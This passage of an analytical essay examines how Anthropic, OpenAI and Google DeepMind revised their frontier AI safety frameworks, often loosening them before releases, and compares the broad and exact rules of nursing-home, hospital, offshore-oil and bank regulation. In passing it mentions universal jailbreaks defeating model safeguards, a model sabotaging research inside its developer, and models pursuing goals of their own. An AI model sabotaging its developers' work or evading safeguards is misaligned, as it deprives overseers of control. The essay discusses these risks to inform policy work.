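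Several revisions came just before a release. Anthropic issued version 2.0 a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and version 2.2 eight days before Claude Opus 4. OpenAI published its April 2025 framework the day before it released o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind published its February 2025 version the day before the wider release of Gemini 2.0. If a developer releases a major model every three months, a revision on a random date has about a 9% chance of falling within the eight days before a release (8 ÷ 90). By chance, about one of the eleven revisions would fall in that window, but at least four did. This doesn't prove that the companies rewrote rules so they could release a model, since staff also discover unclear or unworkable rules while preparing a release.

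The table doesn't cover practice, which can move the other way. OpenAI tightened its handling of research models several times in 2026 while its framework of April 2025 stayed in place. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), though its policy's written conditions apparently did not require it to. In version 3.4, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the conditions don't cover. None of the three developers kept an exact text unchanged throughout, so there is no comparison to show whether a company with a fixed policy would have behaved better.

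### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded insiders who met either description, so the standard no longer covered theft by a skilled engineer acting for personal reasons or by an ordinary employee whom a foreign government had recruited.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained in its change log that the relevant biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft, and few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The other threshold that required ASL-3 security concerned AI research. The main danger there was that a model would sabotage work inside the company,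 which could happen without theft.

The argument about biology doesn't account for how long each kind of failure lasts. A company can fix a jailbreak, but it can't recall a stolen model that someone has posted online. Suppose a serious jailbreak is ten times as likely as a theft and lasts one month, while a stolen model remains useful for three years. For every theft there would be ten jailbreaks, which would cause 10 months of exposure in total, compared with 36 months from the theft. These numbers are invented, but they show that theft could matter more even if it is much less likely.

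Anthropic revised the standard eight days before releasing a model under it, which critics can read as evidence that the company lowered the standard because it could not meet it. Karnofsky's account of the staff's disagreement over insiders gives this some support, since he considered the stricter reading unrealistic. But the same account shows that the old text was unclear, and the revision resolved the ambiguity in favour of the weaker reading.

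Anthropic could have kept the old wording, said publicly that its protection against insiders was incomplete, and set a date for finishing it. It was already working on the problem, and in October 2024 it had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included an insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks and a rule requiring more than one person to authorise access to model weights. Those measures may well have gone ahead, but after May 2025 the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop a sophisticated insider. Version 3.0 reintroduced protection against malicious employees as a recommendation to the whole industry for much more capable models.

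### How the escape clauses grew

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and gave the example of a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have consulted governments before acting.

Version 2.0 replaced this with the footnote about rivals that lacked equivalent safeguards, which is a much more common situation. The exception still applied only if the rival's conduct seriously endangered the world, and Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

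If an ordinary competitor released a model that could help novices make biological weapons, and its filters were poor, version 2.0 might have given Anthropic an excuse to weaken its own filters, while version 1.0 would not have given it an obvious one.

Anthropic's log lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but the wider exception is not one of them. In an announcement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company called the new version "more flexible and nuanced" and said it was keeping its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. That statement gave an accurate picture only to readers who also knew about the exception.

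In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might give up key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. That is a fair description of version 2.0, but the warning in version 1.0 was much narrower. Mowshowitz describes the main change in version 3.0 as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". By that description, Anthropic had made much of the change 16 months earlier, in a clause in version 2.0 that attracted far less attention.

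Google DeepMind's condition, added in February 2025, has a similar basis. The company said its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopt them, because those protections do little good otherwise. Each developer can therefore cite the others' failure to adopt a protection as a reason not to adopt it. Williams and Freund feared that companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had clauses about rivals when it appeared.

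### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 clause has more conditions than Anthropic's second exception. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to changes in what other developers release.

One condition is that OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's, which limits how far standards can fall. If every developer had the same clause, none could go below the least careful developer, but they could all move down to just above that level. Stelling and colleagues make a similar complaint about measuring risk relative to competitors.

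The main protection is therefore the condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Whether an adjustment does so depends on how safeguards fail. Suppose a rival's filter stops 80% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stops 99%. If the filters fail independently, someone who tries both models succeeds 20.8% of the time (1 − 0.80 × 0.99). If OpenAI lowers its filter to 81%, that rises to 35.2%. OpenAI could hardly claim that the risk had not meaningfully increased.

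If the two filters have the same weaknesses, however, every request that gets past OpenAI's filter would also get past the rival's. The attacker would succeed 20% of the time both before and after the change, so OpenAI could lower its protection from 99% to 81% and still meet the condition. An outsider would need test results from both companies to know which case applied. The clause requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment, but its summary does not mention any commitment to publish those results.

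### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, the trial version of December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. This was the risk that a model might change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. If that risk remained High after OpenAI added safeguards, the company could not release the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion outside the framework. It would rely instead on the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The framework would focus on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. The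 last is the most likely, since propaganda usually works gradually and others can respond to it.

That is a coherent reason to treat persuasion differently from an engineered virus. But the old threshold could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model at all, whereas the ban on political campaigning applies to customers and the Model Spec covers how the model should behave. Critics can fairly call the move a loosening, even if OpenAI's total effort against manipulation stayed the same.

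Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion five months later, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies faced the same immature science, so the science alone doesn't explain OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had moved manipulation out of a document it wrote only for itself, but in May 2026 it brought the subject back as one of the categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators.

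### Exact rules that changed before they could bind

Seven of the eight exact clauses became looser and the other was mixed, which is the most one-sided history of any type of clause. This count does not justify critics in concluding that precision gives no protection if a company can amend the text, or defenders in concluding that the exact rules were bad. A company will abandon a good rule that is inconvenient in much the same way as a bad rule that wastes its time.

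Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and admitted four shortfalls. Besides the test that ran three days late, it had replaced the specified tasks for testing autonomy, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one domain, failed to design tests that could establish the required sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. It decided that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track its compliance better.

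The buffer rule deserved to change. It was meant to ensure that a model could grow considerably before it reached a dangerous threshold, but Anthropic said its techniques could not confidently predict such a margin. Although the exact figure did not make the margin measurable, it made the failure easy to describe. A company that had promised only "a suitable buffer" might have had no failure to report.

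Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to define the next level's tests in advance is harder to excuse. The promise was meant to stop the company from developing models at one safety level before it knew how to recognise the next. According to the log, Anthropic dropped it in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. The promise was about to become demanding, as the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards less than two months later. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be a better way to organise the work, but it requires a review rather than a finished set of tests.

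Some revisions replaced one exact rule with another, so outsiders can still check compliance. For example, version 3.4 allows a gap of up to 30 days in a Risk Report's coverage, and Anthropic used all 30 in its August report. The company said the gap would let it be more thorough, and readers at least know how old the information is.

### A threshold that Anthropic rewrote as it came closer

Anthropic worded its threshold for automated AI research in three ways between February and July 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning, which sets a threshold that is harder to reach because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic said on its web page that this did not significantly change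 the substance, but in its log it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the current rate of progress only with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the current rate to be double the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without such help.

Suppose AI capabilities once improved by 10 points a year without AI's help, would now improve by only 6 without it, and actually improve by 13. The current rate is more than twice what people would achieve alone (13 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.2), so a model could meet this part of the threshold under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the rate would have to reach 20, twice the earlier rate. Anthropic's reason is that in a case like this AI would only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and progress might continue at the same pace without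 speeding up further. The distinction is sensible if the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

The change came five weeks before the August Risk Report, when the measured acceleration was close enough to the threshold for the choice of baseline to affect whether it was met. Even so, Anthropic did not use the stricter wording to avoid the finding for long. Zinner reported that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had also listed the change near the front of the August report.

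The revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify as tighter or looser. A model now has to be able to replace an expert team's leading specialist, whereas the old text might also have covered a model that greatly sped up the team's work without being able to do so. But the old text concerned weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and the new one includes weapons about as destructive. Anthropic said the change tracked the danger better. A company that wanted to relax the threshold would have had no reason to lower the level of harm, so this revision looks more like an attempt to describe the problem correctly than the other revisions do.

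### The rewrites still to come

OpenAI had apparently not published its promised rewrite by the end of November. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to its April 2025 update.

Anthropic may also produce a tenth version. Its prospectus discusses possible policy updates "to keep humans in control of frontier model development", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. In OpenAI's case, readers can look in particular for the clause that permits it to adjust requirements when a rival releases a high-risk system, and for the clause at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

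## What other industries show about exact rules and broad standards

Both sides of this debate appeal to older industries. Karnofsky says the best framework he could offer governments today would resemble US drug approval. Under it, developers could choose how to argue that their risks were low, as long as they covered certain topics. Collman and colleagues point to nuclear power, where operators need a deep understanding of a plant before they can legally run it. Other critics point to aviation.

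In all three industries, a government agency has the final say on whether the company has done enough. An AI developer that follows its own safety framework both makes the safety case for its model and decides whether to accept that case. One hypothesis is that broad standards work when they are applied by an independent inspector who can see the actual work and has the power to demand changes. Nursing homes, hospitals, offshore oil and banking provide a rough test of this hypothesis.

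### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

After a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987. One called for a "homelike environment", and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. In the United States, the federal government had more than 500 standards in 1986, cut them to 357, and then added many more under a new law. With state rules included, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand.

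Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, tested whether two sets of inspectors would give the same nursing home the same ratings, and expected the Australian standards to do badly. In each of 50 sampled homes, an experienced nurse carried out an inspection at the same time as the government's team of two or three, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

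The raters gave the homelike environment the same rating in 88% of homes before comparing notes and in 94% afterwards. For the total scores, the reliability coefficient before they compared notes was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement.

American studies had found much less agreement. In Wisconsin, federal inspectors visited 20 homes about a month after state inspectors. Together they cited 437 violations but agreed on only 8% of them. In Tennessee, two teams visited 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. Agreement was highest, at 58% of violations, in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts that two teams inspected at the same time.

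These figures exaggerate the gap, because the Australian percentages count agreement on every standard, while the American ones count only rules that at least one team cited. Suppose two American teams each cite 20 of 500 rules, with five in common. They cite 35 different rules between them, so their overlap is 14% (5 ÷ 35). But they give the same rating on 470 of the 500 rules, which is 94% agreement by the Australian measure.

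The Australian data weaken this objection. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the ratings were "met", and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. The difference was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why the ratings differed. No American inspector could keep a thousand rules in mind. One said that their team never used most of the state's rules and used about 10% of them repeatedly. Teams formed a general impression of what was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite, so the same fault could produce three violations, one or none. The team leader then ticked "met" for all the other rules without discussing them. More rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion. One team thought a home's food problems were so serious that they needed a specialist, so it passed the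 home on every dietary rule. The specialist came two weeks later and failed the home on many of those rules.

The standards were vague, but Australian teams followed a demanding procedure to apply them. They discussed the evidence on each standard and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. If a home appealed against enforcement action, a review panel saw the team's worksheets.

Managers could also prepare more easily for exact checks. Where inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could have sleeping residents wheeled in to raise the number.

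However, the study doesn't separate the effect of having vague standards from the effect of having few. Researchers in Wisconsin had developed a measure of care with only 11 criteria, and American raters applied it fairly consistently, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. The number of rules may therefore have caused much of the trouble. A typical AI safety framework has a handful of capability thresholds, so a developer could make all of them exact without overwhelming anyone.

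Inspectors can also agree on ratings that are wrong. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the initial Australian visits missed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their hypothesis about reliability "may simply not be true", since all the studies were small and had flaws. They also suspected that inspectors in different Australian states rated homes differently, and they did not show that care improved. The Star Tribune, discussing a book that argues for broader regulation, reported that Australian homes "improved measurably", but a study of agreement between inspectors can't support that.

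The later history is less encouraging. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) extended the comparison to England and warned of ritualism, in which people go through the required motions and lose sight of the purpose. In 2016, Australia's accreditation agency found that Oakden, a home in South Australia, met all 44 broad outcomes then in force. A year later, the state's chief psychiatrist reported serious failures of care there, and the home closed. The Australian government then replaced announced reaccreditation visits with unannounced ones.

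### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

From 2001, the British government rated each health care trust in England, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, from zero to three stars each year. About 50 indicators counted towards the rating, but a few exact targets mattered most. Managers of badly rated trusts faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so Bevan and Hood (2006) could compare England with them in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

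In England, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. In Scotland, 10% of those on the waiting list had waited that long, in Wales 16% and in Northern Ireland 22%.

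From 1996, ambulance trusts were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards their star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70% within a year. The target was just as exact before the ratings, so the improvement seems to have come from the consequences of missing it.

Some of the improvement was false. Investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and Bevan and Hood give the example of a suspicious peak in calls recorded at just under eight minutes. Trusts also defined life-threatening emergencies so differently that these made up fewer than 10% of calls in one trust and more than 50% in another. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and others put trolleys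 in hallways and classed them as beds.

The worst harm occurred in work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

Patients' own accounts suggest that the gain was real but smaller than reported. In surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but hospitals had a reason to record short waits.

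The national regulators who issued the ratings were independent, but much of their data came from the hospital trusts themselves, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood say this "audit hole" left the government unable to tell how much of the improvement was genuine, and suspicious readers might think the government preferred not to know.

*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the government published the last star ratings in July 2005. Later judgements of the waiting-time results have been fairly favourable. In its account of the research, the London School of Economics, where Bevan worked, quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that waits fell "sharply and steadily".

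The Health Foundation contrasts two reports on patient safety that disagreed about what rules can do for the quality of care. Robert Francis, a barrister, wanted vigorously enforced minimum standards, while the group led by the clinician Don Berwick put more faith in a culture of learning.

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but add independent audits of the data, random visits, and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors would measure and when. They also thought visits could uncover problems that no statistic would show, because staff often tip off inspectors.

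### Safety cases in the North Sea

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and 167 people died. Workers had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. British regulations at the time set many detailed requirements for equipment. The Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, sent inspectors to check compliance.

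Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that a recent inspection of the platform had been too superficial to test its safety. In 1990 he recommended that each operator prepare a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is safe enough to run. The government made safety cases compulsory under 1992 regulations and moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no role in promoting production.

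In a safety case, an operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, estimate the risks, and show that it has reduced them to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that standard, it must take a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator also has to describe how managers will keep the safeguards working.

Suppose a fire wall costs £2 million and would reduce the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years, it would prevent 0.5 deaths on average (50 × 0.0005 × 20). If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £1 million, half the cost of the wall. The phrase "grossly disproportionate" doesn't settle whether the operator has to build the wall, so somebody has to judge whether twice the benefit is too much to spend.

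In Britain, the HSE makes that judgement. An operator can't run an installation until the HSE has accepted its safety case, and inspectors can visit and stop dangerous work. The reforms also kept some exact rules, such as a requirement for emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. The "strong argument" that Anthropic's policy recommends for highly capable models resembles a safety case, but no body like the HSE has to accept it before work continues.

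British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since then, and operators have reported fewer oil and gas leaks. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for safety cases in particular, because operators also improved equipment and training after the disaster. Such disasters were also rare before. If the old system would have produced one every 25 years on average, the chance of 38 years without one would still be about 22%.

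The American and Australian records don't settle the matter either. The Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people in 2010 under largely prescriptive American rules, seemed to favour the British approach. But Australia had already moved to rules based on objectives when the Montara well off its coast blew out in 2009 and leaked oil for more than ten weeks. Under those rules, the company proposed how to keep its well safe and the Northern Territory's government approved the plan. The official inquiry blamed the company's poor practices and found that the regulator checked so little that it was unlikely to discover them.

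A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had written the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, which had hired an outside adviser to check the work. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and that a careful safety case could have prevented the loss. An AI developer whose earlier models have done no serious harm could assume the same about its next one.

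### Simple and complex measures of bank capital

A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The simplest measure of whether a bank has enough is the leverage ratio, its capital divided by its total assets. International rules have relied more on a risk-weighted ratio, which gives safe assets less weight than risky ones, and have let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own models.

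For example, a bank with £4 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If the average risk weight is 50%, its assets count as £50 billion and its risk-weighted ratio is 8%. If the bank's new model lowers the average weight to 25%, the risk-weighted ratio doubles to 16%, but the bank still has the same £4 billion to cover losses.

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and Madouros compared the leverage ratio with the risk-weighted ratio for about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio distinguished the banks that later failed or needed rescue from those that survived, while the risk-weighted ratio did not. The international rules had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004 and 616 in 2010.

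The title refers to a dog that can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. Financial crises are rare, so a complicated model has little relevant data to learn from and can easily mistake accidents of the past for general patterns. A simple measure may do better because it relies on fewer estimates. Supporters of simple rules also argue that such rules are easier to monitor and harder to game (Kwak, 2012).

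This evidence counts against very detailed regulation and against the discretion banks had in estimating their own risk weights. It doesn't favour vague wording, since the leverage ratio is an exact number. The Bank of England's press summary, *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), says that complex regulation may be poorly suited to controlling crises. Haldane and Madouros nevertheless wanted supervisors to use more judgement, and trusted an experienced public official's discretion more than a bank's.

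The comparison is limited because it covers one crisis and the researchers knew which banks had failed when they chose what to compare. The leverage ratio also treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike, so a bank that had to meet only this requirement could take more risk without needing more capital. Later analysis by Bank of England staff found that a small set of measures, including both ratios, identified failing banks with fewer false alarms than any one measure alone. International regulators have kept both ratios and set a minimum leverage ratio of 3%.

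The amount of computing used to train a model may be AI's closest equivalent to a leverage ratio. It is a crude measure of risk, because a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. But a developer would find it harder to dispute that number than to dispute whether its models "significantly help" a novice.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, shows that an independent judge is not always enough. Its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, relied heavily on broad principles and had legal powers to inspect banks and demand changes. In June 2007 it approved the bank's use of its own risk models, which lowered the capital the bank needed, and Northern Rock announced a higher dividend. In September, depositors queued in the streets to withdraw their savings. The supervisor's internal review later found that the agency had not supervised the bank closely enough.

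### Whether the inspector made the difference

These cases and counter-examples differ in what the person judging compliance actually examined.

| Case | Requirement | Who judged | What they relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian nursing homes, around 1990 | Broad | Government teams | Visits, staff, residents | Consistent ratings that missed deeper problems |
| Oakden, 2016 | Broad | National agency | Announced audit | Full marks, then a scandal |
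| English hospitals, 2001–05 | Exact | National regulators | Mostly the trusts' own data | Real gains and widespread gaming |
| British North Sea since the 1990s | Mostly broad | HSE | Safety cases and visits | No repeat of Piper Alpha |
| Montara, 2009 | Broad | Northern Territory government | Mostly the company's documents | Blowout |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Broad | Financial Services Authority | Too little close supervision | Run on the bank |

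The two better results for broad standards both came from inspectors who visited regularly and questioned what they were told. The regulators at Oakden, Montara and Northern Rock were also independent and had legal powers, but the results there were worse. The original hypothesis is therefore too generous, because independence, access and powers seem to help only if inspectors use them, which takes time, skill and a willingness to annoy the company.

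That version of the hypothesis is hard to disprove. After a disaster, an inquiry usually finds that the regulator was lax, but nobody investigates equally lax regulators whose industries were lucky. A fair test would rate the regulators before anyone knew the results, and none of these studies did that.

*Testing an expected utility model of corporate deterrence*, a study of nursing-home managers, found partial evidence that homes complied better when detection was more certain, but no evidence that more certain or more severe penalties improved compliance. The available penalties covered a narrow range, so the result may not apply to a regulator that can close a business. It does suggest that a good chance of detection can improve compliance even when the penalty is modest.

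Organisations can sometimes judge themselves well. Bevan and Hood describe how St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work before the government acted. In the Australian research, 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes soon after an inspection. Their ratings matched the inspectors' 92% of the time, though the directors were somewhat more generous. But they had just been inspected, and 93% of all directors had taken a course on what the standards meant, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well managers who expect no inspection would judge themselves.

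The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of self-assessment in aviation, an industry critics often hold up as a model. American regulators let Boeing employees carry out much of the aircraft's safety certification. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators criticised this delegation. Aviation has far more exact rules than AI does, but they didn't prevent Boeing from influencing how its own staff applied them.

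AI developers have no inspector of the kind that made broad standards workable in Australian nursing homes. No outside body has both close access to a developer and the power to stop its work. METR has close access to Anthropic, but only by invitation. California's officials can sue a developer, but the developer doesn't need them to approve its safety case before it releases a model.

Even with those powers, an inspector of AI developers would face a harder job than the Australian teams did. Experienced nurses largely agree on what neglect looks like, and an inspector who visits dozens of homes learns what an ordinary one is like. There are only a few frontier developers to compare, and nobody has seen adequate safeguards for the most capable future models. Two honest inspectors might therefore disagree about whether a safety argument was "strong".

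Governments could test this cheaply, as the Braithwaites did, by sending two teams to the same developer at the same time. The teams would rate its safeguards separately, and the government would publish how often they agreed before and after comparing notes. If they agreed on the security of the company's network but not on whether its models might pursue goals of their own, regulators would know that a broad standard was already usable for network security, but that inspectors needed something more definite to assess the models' goals.
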